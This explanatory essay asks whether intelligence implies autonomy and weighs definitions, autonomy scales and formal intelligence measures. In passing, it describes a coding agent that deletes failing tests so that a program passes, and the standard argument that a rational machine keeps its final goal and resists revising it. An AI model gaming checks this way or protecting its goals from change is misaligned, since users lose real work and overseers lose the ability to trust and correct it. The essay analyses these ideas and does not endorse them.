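# Does Intelligence Imply Autonomy? The Claim and Its Consequences for AI Risk Assessment

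## The claim and the terms it uses

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how intelligence and autonomy are related. In a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni said that people expect the two together because the intelligence they know best is their own, and people are also autonomous. Some authors go further and hold that any degree of intelligence brings with it some degree of autonomy, which is known here as the entailment claim. The claim matters in practice because people infer from it that every AI system, however modest, carries some risk.

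The inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any intelligence involves some autonomy.
2. Any autonomy involves some risk.
3. So any intelligence involves some risk.

If both premises are true and "autonomy" means the same thing in each, the conclusion follows. If I, A and R are the amounts of intelligence, autonomy and risk in a system, step 1 is "whenever I > 0, A > 0" and step 2 is "whenever A > 0, R > 0". Neither step includes a rate at which A increases with I or R increases with A, so a system with a great deal of I could have a tiny A and an even smaller R, and the argument would still be sound.

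Anyone who assesses AI systems must first decide which ones to assess. If the argument holds, assessors cannot exclude any system for being too simple or too passive to matter, and must instead ask how much risk each one poses and of what kind. If the argument fails, it does not follow that some systems are safe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people can do severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy, so the conclusion can be true of a system even if step 1 is false of it. Sienicki and Sienicki also reject the inference from "more capable" to "more dangerous", and treat autonomy and access to the outside world as conditions separate from capability.

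The claim is also only that intelligence implies autonomy, not the reverse. *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (Sritriratanarak and Garcia, 2023) observes that many machines act on their own with no intelligence at all. Only an intelligent system with no autonomy at all would be a counterexample, so a washing machine that runs its cycle unattended is not evidence against the claim.

### The terms

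Intelligence is the ability to learn, infer and solve problems across varied situations. For example, a visitor uses it to work out an unfamiliar city's bus network from two rides and a torn map. Sritriratanarak and Garcia divide intelligence into learning, stored knowledge and reasoning, and they distinguish it from skill. A table that listed the best response to every possible input would do its task perfectly without understanding anything. Other authors define intelligence by success at reaching goals. *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, traces one such definition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for whom intelligence is skill at finding the best means to a given end. The choice of definition matters because one that mentions goals already assumes part of what step 1 is supposed to establish.

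Capability is what a system can do when it is given a task and tries to do it, as measured by tests. A driving test, for example, measures how well a person can drive, not whether anyone will let them use a car. For AI agents (systems that take actions in an environment), *Defining AI Agents* (2026) equates capability with performance on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The compendium also reports that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a published autonomy rating may actually measure capability.

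Autonomy, used without a qualifier, means operational independence, or how far a system produces outputs or acts without a human specifying or approving each step. An office assistant who may pay any bill under fifty euros without asking has a little autonomy, and one who runs the whole account has more. Researchers have not settled on a definition. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) acknowledges this and adopts the view that autonomy is continuous and has several dimensions. In a much stronger sense of the word, an autonomous being generates its own goals. Wheeler's *Autonomy* asks what an intelligent machine would need to be autonomous in this sense.

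Agency is the capacity to choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal. A person who feels a draught and gets up to shut the window exercises agency. Whether the term applies to machines is contested, because philosophers commonly explain action by an agent's beliefs and desires, and *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) notes that AI systems are not known to have such mental states. Engineers tend to use a less demanding definition. Sritriratanarak and Garcia attribute agency to a simple controller that picks settings to bring a variable to a target value. In their view, the controller has agency without autonomy if it only recommends settings that a person must apply.

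The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues give a more demanding account in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). They base agency on three properties, each a matter of degree: affordances, which are the actions open to a system through its tools, permissions and connections; goal-directedness, which is how far it favours some outcomes over others and adjusts its behaviour to bring them about; and intelligence. On this account, intelligence is one part of agency, and a system could in principle have it without the other two.

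Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, a definition the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses. The report's glossary distinguishes risk from a hazard, which is any event or activity that could cause harm. Walking on an icy pavement, for example, is a hazard. The risk depends on how likely the walker is to fall and how bad the injury would be, so it differs between a student and a frail man of eighty.

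### Three example systems

A spam filter reads each incoming message, estimates the probability that it is junk and moves it to a separate folder if the estimate passes a threshold. Nobody approves the individual decisions, so the filter has operational independence, but it can only do one thing with a message. Whether it has goals depends on how it was built. Bengio and colleagues hold that a classifier is not goal-directed if its training only rewards accurate probabilities, but that a classifier that artificially counts one class twice as heavily as another does have a preference. Designers of spam filters have a good reason to add such a weighting, because losing a real letter is worse than seeing one more advertisement. By this standard, two filters that look the same to their users could differ in whether they are goal-directed.

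The next system is a chatbot that only answers questions. It consists of a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. It has no tools, so it can only receive and produce text. No one checks each sentence before it appears, but a person must read the answer and decide what to do with it. Bengio and colleagues do not consider a model of human text goal-directed in itself. They add that developers usually make it goal-directed afterwards, by training it to follow instructions and to produce answers that human raters prefer.

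A coding agent can use the same kind of language model as a chatbot, with added software that lets it edit files and run commands on a computer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act, with direct effects on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody relies on it, but a coding agent's wrong command may delete a folder before anyone has read the command.

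A developer could build the chatbot and the coding agent on the same model. The model's learned abilities would be identical in both, but the coding agent would have far greater affordances and probably far more independence.

### Three readings of step 1

"Any intelligence involves some autonomy" can be a claim about what the words mean, a prediction about machines, or a description of what people build, and different evidence is relevant to each.

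On the definitional reading, step 1 is true because of what "intelligence" or "autonomy" means. *Intelligence Entails Ethics* (Morari, 2026), a self-published essay, follows the cyberneticians of the 1940s and 1950s in defining intelligence as goal-directed behaviour. Under that definition, every intelligent system is goal-directed, and no experiment could show otherwise. But a system can be goal-directed without being operationally independent. The controller that only recommends a setting pursues a target, yet it waits for a person at every step. Even a reader who accepts the definition therefore needs a further argument to reach step 1.

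Setting a low bar for autonomy also makes the premise true by definition. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), which draws on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, credits language models with "a certain level of autonomy", on the grounds that their outputs reflect goals or values encoded in their training data and that they handle complex tasks without direct intervention. The spam filter and a pocket calculator also work without direct intervention, which suggests that the bar is too low to separate the systems that concern an assessor from those that do not.

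The tendency reading is a prediction that autonomy or goal-directedness will become more likely or more pronounced as systems become more capable. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the reasons people give for expecting this before criticising the wider case for existential risk. One is that machine learning may produce goal-directed systems even when nobody intended it to. Another comes from coherence arguments, which hold roughly that a system with inconsistent preferences defeats its own purposes and so has reason to become more consistent. If these arguments succeed, a system with some goal-directedness may acquire more of it over time. Bales and colleagues describe a related mechanism, in which training a system to do complex real-world tasks might lead it to pursue goals, because goals help with such tasks. They also report the opposing view of the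 researcher Eric Drexler, who argues that advanced AI without goals in this sense is possible and desirable.

Measurements can count for or against a tendency. But a tendency can have exceptions, and step 1 allows none because it covers *any* intelligence. Showing only the tendency therefore supports a weaker conclusion, such as that more capable systems should be examined more closely by default.

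On the choice reading, intelligent systems are autonomous because people make them so. The first reason on Grace's list is that goal-directed behaviour is likely to be worth money. Bales and colleagues give the example of Auto-GPT, an assistant that added internet access and other interactive abilities to the chatbot ChatGPT. The Singapore document records that the deployment of agents rose sharply during 2025, as did their levels of autonomy. This alone doesn't show whether choice or tendency was responsible, because the systems also became more capable over the same period.

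Separating the two would require holding capability fixed while varying independence. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) do this for an imaginary agent with a fixed model, set of tools, computer and user request. They describe how it would work if its user directed every decision, shared the work, or only watched. They note that even a highly capable agent acts with little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Because this is an illustration and not an experiment, it shows that designers have a choice, but not how reliably a real system would keep within the limits they chose. If the choice reading is right, step 1 is false as a universal statement, though it may describe most of the products on sale.

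The main positions in the dispute only partly match these readings. Morari and others tie intelligence to agency, holding that a system without goals would not count as intelligent. Others think the two can be built separately, including Bengio and colleagues, whose proposed Scientist AI would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. The last two positions are compatible.

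### The weakness of "some degree"

Step 1 refers to *some* autonomy and step 2 to *some* risk. Such claims are easy to defend because any amount above zero makes them true, but for the same reason an assessor learns almost nothing from them. The argument gives the same result for the spam filter, the chatbot and the coding agent.

Some invented figures show how much that verdict leaves out. Suppose the filter wrongly discards one genuine message in 10,000. A user who receives 50 genuine messages a day loses one about every 200 days, and most of those losses will be trivial. Now suppose the coding agent issues one destructive command in 10,000 and runs 500 commands a day on a company's live database. It does serious damage about every 20 days. The error rate per step is the same, but the cases differ in the number of steps, how much each step can affect, and the chance that somebody catches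 the mistake in time, and none of these factors appears in the argument.

People also tend to strengthen weak claims like this one when they repeat them. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes this happening to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The usual arguments for that thesis aim to show only that few such pairings are impossible, but readers who know "orthogonal" as a statistical term for "uncorrelated" may infer a much stronger claim. The similar mistake with the entailment claim is to move from "some autonomy" to "enough autonomy to worry about", which nothing in the three steps justifies.

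People can also make the opposite mistake and treat an attack on the strong claim as a refutation of the weak one. *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a news item from the University of Washington's computer science department, quotes Etzioni's complaint that the popular dystopian picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He compares the fear that AI will act for its own purposes to the idea of a calculator starting its own calculations. He is objecting to the idea of a machine that sets its own goals. One can agree with him entirely and still maintain that a spam filter sorts email without human approval, which is all the autonomy that step 1 requires when "autonomy" is used in the operational sense.

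The same ambiguity could undermine the three-step argument. Step 1 is most plausible if "autonomy" means working without approval for each action, while step 2 may seem plausible partly because readers picture a machine that pursues its own goals. If the meaning of "autonomy" changes between these two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

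## What autonomy means and how it comes in degrees

Writers on AI use "autonomy" in at least five senses, and step 1 is true in only some of them. In the weakest sense, a machine is autonomous if it works without supervision, while in the most demanding sense it must build and maintain itself, as living things do.

### Working alone and learning

In engineering, autonomy usually means operational independence. Feng and colleagues start from a definition common in robotics, the ability to run for a long time without a human operator, and adapt it to software by asking how far the designers meant an agent to work without its user. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, says that building machines with this kind of independence is the central aim of AI and robotics. He notes that until recently engineers could do so only by controlling the machine's surroundings. An assembly-line robot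 works reliably because people have arranged everything around it, whereas a self-driving car has to choose its actions on roads that nobody has prepared for it. People still set the purpose of both machines. The car chooses its lane and speed on the way to a destination its passenger has picked.

Wheeler's milder kind of autonomy requires slightly more than operational independence, because people must cede significant control over some area of activity to the system. He argues that a car would not be autonomous in any reasonable sense if it had to ask a person before classifying an object or acting. Under the plain definition of operational independence, that car would still be slightly autonomous, because it scans the road and works out what to ask without help.

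*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, uses the word in a different sense. In this sense, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of on what it has perceived and learned. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns which rooms get dirty on which days is therefore more autonomous than one that follows its maker's timetable, though both clean equally well with nobody home. The two senses are easy to confuse, and Totschnig cites this textbook as an example of the first.

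Wheeler draws on the philosopher Margaret Boden to explain why learning should count towards autonomy. If two agents with identical mechanisms learn from different experiences, they will come to respond differently to the same situation, and their shared design will no longer explain what each of them does. This reasoning fits a robot that keeps learning while it works better than it fits most language models, which learn from a large collection of text before release and usually stay fixed while people use them. The developers also choose the text and decide which answers to reward. It is debatable whether such training counts as the system's own experience or as its designers' knowledge in another form.

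### Choosing the steps towards a goal

A system can also be autonomous in the sense that it chooses its own steps towards a goal. A gardener whose client wants roses by June decides when to dig, prune and feed, but the client chose the roses. Totschnig calls a goal like growing the roses "final" and goals like digging and pruning "instrumental".

AI companies often have this sense in mind when they sell agents. *Defining AI Agents* compares two of their definitions. Anthropic describes agents as systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use, so the models choose their own steps. OpenAI describes them as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, which a system could do by following a fixed procedure.

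Some definitions appear to require more than they do. Totschnig gives the example of Witkowski and Stathis, who require an autonomous agent to set and maintain "its own agenda of goals". In their model, however, somebody has already given the agent a ranking of preferences that determines which goals go on the agenda. The agent therefore chooses only its instrumental goals.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020) describes two main ways engineers represent goals. A utility function scores every possible outcome, and the system looks for the action with the highest expected score. In the older tradition of AI planning, a goal is a state of the world that the system either has or has not brought about. Both kinds of system choose their own steps, but only the planner has a point at which it has finished. For example, a planning goal might be "enough paper clips", while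 a utility function might correspond to "as many paper clips as possible".

### Setting one's own goals

In philosophy, autonomy usually means more than choosing the steps toward a goal. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and Totschnig takes from Immanuel Kant the idea that an autonomous being gives itself the law it lives by. Someone who decides to devote her life to the pursuit of knowledge is autonomous in this sense. Totschnig calls this "full autonomy". It corresponds to self-set goals, which are final goals that a system chooses or revises for itself.

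Wheeler argues that a machine would have full autonomy only if it could form its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience and evidence. The ability to inspect and modify its own mechanisms would not be enough, because the machine could use it entirely in the service of somebody else's plan. To make the requirement easier to study, Wheeler uses the philosophical concept of pro-attitudes, roughly the desires, values and beliefs that reflect what a person approves of or prefers. An autonomous person can take on new ones. Some researchers have proposed that the brain does this by Bayesian inference, a method of updating probabilities on new evidence, and AI engineers have used Bayesian methods for years. Wheeler therefore sees a possible route to full autonomy in machines. He leaves open what would make a life-plan the machine's own and whether the machine would have to be conscious.

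Many writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, have held that a rational machine would never revise its final goal. They argue that a rational agent judges every action by how well it serves its current final goal, and that giving up this goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it.

Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paper clips. It predicts that it will make a million paper clips if it keeps this goal, but a thousand paper clips and a million staples if it rewrites the goal to favour staples. Because it judges both options by its current goal, it counts only the paper clips and leaves the goal alone, even though the rewritten machine would have valued the staples.

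Totschnig points out that this view has produced both the fear that a very capable machine would pursue a foolish goal without limit and the hope that a machine with a good goal would serve people loyally forever. Bostrom's scenario of an AI that turns the universe into paper clips illustrates the fear.

People do change their ultimate aims, which looks like a counterexample to the standard view. A campaigner, for example, may abandon politics and live for her family. Defenders of the view reply that she never had a single well-defined final goal, only a mix of instincts and social influences whose relative strength changed over time, and that engineers can build machines without this flaw. It also seems unintelligent never to reconsider one's goals, but the defenders answer that this judgement projects human habits onto machines. Totschnig concedes that both replies have some force. Segerdahl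 (2022), a commentary on Totschnig's article, observes that participants in the debate seem to assume they should find the *right* human self-image to project onto future AI, and suggests that they might do better to question that aim.

Totschnig mainly objects to the assumption behind the standard argument that what an agent wants is separate from what it believes about the world. He argues that the two are connected in two ways.

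One difficulty is deciding what the goal means. Suppose a machine built to make paper clips has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it. It has to decide whether the bent wires it is still making are paper clips, and if it decides they are not, it will stop. Totschnig thinks that writing the goal in technical terms does not remove the difficulty, because technical terms depend on scientific theories. The definition of the metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. If a theory turns out to be wrong, a goal that relies on it may lose its meaning. Nobody today could carry out an instruction to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning materials gave off.

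The other connection concerns whether the goal is worth pursuing. A general AI is one that understands the world broadly and understands itself as part of it. Totschnig argues that such an AI would know that goals are justified by values, and would adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or an individual's will, but he expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever view is right.

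The argument about meaning shows that a machine might act very differently from how its makers intended, which is reason enough for concern. It less clearly shows that the machine would set its own goals. A judge who applies an old constitution to a new technology may reach a result its drafters never imagined, but she is still trying to apply their text. Totschnig nevertheless counts reinterpretation as full autonomy for practical purposes.

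If the argument about validity worked, the machine really would be setting its own goals. Totschnig regards the argument as incontrovertible, but it also needs the premise that an agent will stop pursuing a goal it sees no justification for. Smokers often keep smoking even though they see no justification for it. A defender of the standard view can therefore accept everything Totschnig says about what a general AI would understand, but deny that this understanding would change what it does.

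Dennis, a computer scientist, finds a different weakness in the standard view, which assumes that an agent can predict the effects of its actions perfectly. No agent can, so a machine that refused every action it expected to change its utility function might still change it by accident. Real systems also have limited time and memory, so designers may have them settle for a good enough action or prefer a safe action to the one with the highest expected score. Dennis argues that such systems might sometimes change their utility functions deliberately. Deliberate changes matter more for full autonomy than accidental ones, because an agent whose goal changes by mistake has not chosen its new goal.

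Dennis also doubts that an agent has to be able to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. She expects that many ordinary observers would call a machine fully autonomous if it had the fixed goal of benefiting humanity, made paper clips until there were enough, and then moved on to whatever people needed next. Totschnig would presumably disagree, since the machine's final goal never changes.

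Even if Totschnig is right, his conclusion does not support the claim that intelligence implies autonomy. He argues only that a fully autonomous AI is possible, not that one could exist today, and he limits the argument to general intelligence. He says a self-driving car cannot learn about anything outside road traffic, so it cannot develop an understanding that would change its goal. On his account, a system can therefore have some intelligence and no autonomy in this sense.

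### Producing and maintaining oneself

The enactive tradition in cognitive science, which explains the mind through the activity of living bodies, bases its account of autonomy on self-maintenance. Wheeler summarises a version associated with the biologist Francisco Varela, in which a system is autonomous if it consists of interdependent processes that continually produce the boundary between the system and its surroundings, and that determine which outside disturbances it can encounter and remain viable. A living cell fits this description because its chemical reactions build the membrane that contains them.

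Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which they think only organisms currently do. They use "agentic" for AI products that merely give an impression of autonomous, goal-directed behaviour. A coding agent does not maintain itself, since it depends on people for electricity and replacement hardware.

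This sense is the furthest from what engineers mean, but a system could be autonomous in this sense without being autonomous in all the others. A bacterium maintains itself without having a life-plan, and a machine might one day form a life-plan while technicians looked after its hardware. A system can therefore have a lot of autonomy in one sense and none in another.

### The five senses applied to five systems

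The table below applies each sense of autonomy to the three example systems from the previous section, as well as to a thermostat and a chess engine. The thermostat reads a temperature and turns the heating on or off. This is not intelligence by any ordinary standard, so the thermostat cannot be a counterexample to step 1, but it helps show which senses of autonomy are so weak that almost any machine satisfies them.

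| System | Works without approval of each step | Owes its behaviour to learning | Chooses steps towards a goal | Sets its own final goals | Produces and maintains itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Spam filter | Yes | Only if it learned from examples | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | Depends on the engine | Yes | No | No |
| Question-answering chatbot | Yes, within each answer | Yes, mostly before release | Disputed | No | No |
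| Coding agent | Yes | Yes, mostly before release | Yes | No | No |
| **Is step 1 true of the four AI systems?** | **Yes** | **Not of all** | **Not of all** | **No** | **No** |

Step 1 holds in every case only for the sense of autonomy in the first column, and a thermostat also counts as autonomous in that sense. Defending the entailment claim in that sense therefore relies on a property that intelligent systems share with thermostats.

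Chess engines complicate the learning column. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, while early versions of Stockfish judged positions with a formula programmers wrote by hand. The newsletter Import AI (2023) reports that DeepMind researchers put both programs in the same category, superhuman AI for a narrow task. A program can therefore play intelligently without having learned to. Counting only programs that learn as intelligent would make step 1 true by definition in this column.

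The chatbot's entry under goals is "disputed" because observers disagree about how to describe the same behaviour. A chatbot solving an algebra problem picks a method and works through several intermediate results. Gardner and Baulin report that some critics regard this as sophisticated mimicry and argue that language models have no goal-directedness apart from the prompts they receive. The spam filter is a simpler case because it sorts each message in a single step and has no intermediate steps to choose, although its designers may have given it a preference by weighting one kind of error more heavily.

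Engineering practice partly explains the "no" entries under final goals. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) describes an intelligent system as one that helps a user with tasks the user defines, either by acting on its surroundings or by recommending what to do. Such systems get their final goals from outside, though they can pursue them in unexpected ways. A coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests that fail. Nobody approved that step, so the agent has exceeded its permitted autonomy, but it is still pursuing the goal it was given.

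### Scales of autonomy

Most published scales rank operational independence, and they divide it up in different ways.

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) studies remotely controlled underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. An operator could move an arm by hand, or store a routine for taking a nut off a bolt and run it by pressing a button. The report's ten-level scale ranks such arrangements by how much of a decision the computer takes over.

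Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give a later version of this scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the human does everything unaided. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, which it narrows to a few at level 3 and to one at level 4. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. If nobody is paying attention, then, the computer does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting, and the levels differ in whether it informs the human afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

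Parasuraman and colleagues also distinguish four jobs a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital might let software read every scan and rank the patients by urgency, but leave all treatment decisions to doctors. The software would rate high for analysis and low for choosing actions, so no single level would describe it well.

The driving-automation levels, set by the engineering standards body SAE International, run from 0 to 5 according to how driving is divided between the car and its driver. At level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, but a person must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over as long as it stays within its conditions, and a level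 5 car can drive wherever a human could. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own AI agents by risk, cites these levels as an example of how a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at DeepMind rate AI systems on performance and generality, and treat autonomy separately. Their autonomy levels, as listed by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describe the AI's role. Level 0 involves no AI. At level 1 the AI is a tool for routine parts of a task, at level 2 a consultant that plays a substantial part when a person calls on it, at level 3 an equal collaborator, at level 4 an expert that leads the work, and at level 5 a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues associate different risks with different levels, including the loss of human skills at level 1 and, at level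 5, misalignment, in which a system's goals conflict with what people want.

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role of the user. They illustrate each level with the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises documents on request | Plan and direct all the work |
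| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and carries out its share | Edit the plan and take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supply passwords and approve or reject actions |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report | Read the activity log and shut the agent down |

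Levels 3 and 4 can look alike because the agent contacts its user in both. At level 3 it might ask what the user wants from the report, while at level 4 it chooses a format and asks the user only to confirm it.

The same word or number can mean different things on different scales. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for the AI, while Feng and colleagues use it for the human. Equal collaboration is level 3 on the first scale and level 2 on the second. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* uses a scale on which a system's level rises both as its users provide less input and as its developers write less of the code that determines what it does. An assessor therefore learns little from a company's report of a "level 3 agent" unless the company also names the scale.

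### Why the levels are ranks

A higher level means more independence than a lower level on the same scale, but no scale has a unit of independence. Level 4 is therefore not twice level 2, and it isn't useful to say that a company with one agent at level 1 and another at level 5 has an average of level 3. Some gaps between levels can also matter more than others. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a level 4 agent that needs a user's approval to do so. They argue that the two agents pose similar risks if the user can give that approval with a simple click.

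The driving levels raise the same problem. A driverless shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace would be at level 4, while a car that drives itself on motorways but may need a person to take over would be at level 3. The shuttle ranks higher even though the car handles faster and more complicated traffic.

The number of approvals an agent seeks per hundred actions is an unreliable measure of its autonomy, because it depends on how the agent's software logs actions. Suppose a coding agent edits 100 files and asks for approval twice. The rate is 2 per cent if the software logs each edit as an action, but 20 per cent if it logs each batch of ten edits as one action, even though the agent is equally independent in both cases.

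Autonomy also has several dimensions. Boden's account, as Wheeler presents it, measures an agent on three of them: how far experience has shaped its behaviour, how far that behaviour arises from within the system rather than from outside direction, and how far the agent can examine and change its own mechanisms. In a well-known computer simulation of flocking birds, each bird follows three simple rules about its neighbours, and a flock forms without any central plan. The simulation does well on the second dimension, but its birds do not learn or reflect. Whether the flock is more or less autonomous than a chatbot depends on how much weight we give each dimension.

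The lowest level of a scale matters for the entailment claim because step 1 requires only autonomy above zero. On Morris and colleagues' scale, zero means there is no AI. Feng and colleagues' scale starts at 1. No AI agent can score zero on either scale, so step 1 is true of every agent rated on them. This result follows from where the designers chose to start the scales, so the ratings are not evidence that intelligence produces autonomy.

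### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues imagine an agent with the same abilities at all five levels of autonomy, which is why they reject the idea that autonomy inevitably follows from capability. A developer can also let a much less capable agent do simple, well-defined tasks on its own.

They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but processes figures all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for advice has more agency and less autonomy. A developer can therefore restrict what an agent can affect without making it consult anyone, or make it consult people without restricting what it can affect.

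*Levels of AGI* supports a weaker version of this view. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, greater capability makes new levels of autonomy possible but does not determine which one people should use. Capability limits how much independence is practical, and developers choose a level within that limit. Feng and colleagues themselves accept that capability influences autonomy.

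Autonomy and capability are harder to separate in practice. Feng and colleagues ask how a level 4 agent can know when to seek approval, since it may be hard to tell which actions are consequential. An agent that fails to recognise a dangerous command will run it without asking, so keeping to the intended level takes some capability. Their proposed test has a related weakness. Testers first run the agent on tasks without help and rate it at level 5 if it succeeds. If it fails, they increase the user's involvement round by round until it passes. A capable agent could pass the first round even if its developers had designed it to consult users at every stage. The test would then measure how much help the agent needs instead of how much user involvement its designers intended, which is what the definition concerns.

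The argument also applies only to operational independence. Requiring approval for each action lets a developer control how far an agent works alone, but not whether its model has learned to favour some outcomes over others. An agent at level 1 could still make suggestions that steer its user towards a particular result.

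## Arguments that any intelligence involves some autonomy

Step 1 looks false if designers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities, as Feng and colleagues hold. A defender of the entailment claim has to show that some autonomy remains whatever the designers choose. Arguments for this can start from the meaning of "intelligence", the reasons people use intelligent systems, or what a system does while it reasons. They support the claim for different senses of autonomy, and none shows that an intelligent system must set its own goals.

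### The argument from definition

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then anything intelligent must be an agent of some kind, because only something that has goals and acts on them can achieve them. Legg and Hutter (2007) state this definition mathematically in *Universal Intelligence*. They surveyed definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and concluded that the common core is an agent's ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment.

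In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. Their example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is to guess "one" every round. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

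The formula adds up an agent's results over all such games:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
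- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

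The weights favor agents that do well in simple environments. Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits, so that their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that collects half the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the other scores 1/16. A specialist that collects all the reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores 1/1,024, which is 64 times lower. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, a very low score, below that of a basic program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. Nobody can calculate the exact scores, because no program can compute K for every environment, so the formula is a definition of intelligence rather than a usable test.

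*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights because it rejects Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as a justification for them. It supports the broader idea of relating intelligence to how well something makes decisions.

For step 1, the weights matter less than V, the expected reward. Every term in the sum contains V, so the formula can measure only things that send out actions and receive rewards. If a system understood a great deal but did nothing with its understanding, that understanding would not raise its score. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without any objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but reply that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. That is a reason to leave such systems out of a measure, but it does not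 show that they are impossible. Like other definitions that mention goals, the formula is based on an assumed link between intelligence and agency and is not evidence for it.

The formula also counts any rule that turns a history into outputs as an agent, including a program that prints the digits of a fixed number and ignores everything it observes. Even an agent that acts at random scores above zero, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does, so a positive score doesn't prove that a system is pursuing anything.

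The formula also does not distinguish an agent that acts directly from one that must submit every suggestion to a supervisor for approval, because the supervisor can be part of the environment. The definition may imply that a *highly* intelligent system is goal-directed, in the sense that it reliably reaches targets. But the environment's rewards determine those targets, and the definition does not settle whether the system operates independently.

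Other definitions do not mention action. In two that Legg and Hutter's survey includes, Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, and Herbert Woodrow defined it as "the capacity to acquire capacity". If intelligence is efficient learning, as Woodrow's phrase suggests, a system that can tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones after seeing 50 photographs is more intelligent than one that needs 5,000, even though neither has to act on what it learns.

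Intelligence could also be defined as accurate inference. In the C-Test, devised by José Hernández-Orallo, people or machines continue sequences such as "a, d, g, j" (the answer is "m"), and each sequence is graded by its complexity. Legg and Hutter describe their own measure as a generalisation of this test from passive environments, which the test-taker cannot influence, to active ones, which it can. They prefer the active version because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Someone who thinks an insightful spectator is intelligent can accept this and still reject step 1.

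Legg and Hutter argue against some alternative definitions of intelligence, saying that defining it as abstract thinking only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking, and that a definition based on knowledge might make a library intelligent. The library example is a good objection to defining intelligence as stored knowledge, but a weaker one to defining it as efficient learning or accurate inference, since a library can't learn or infer.

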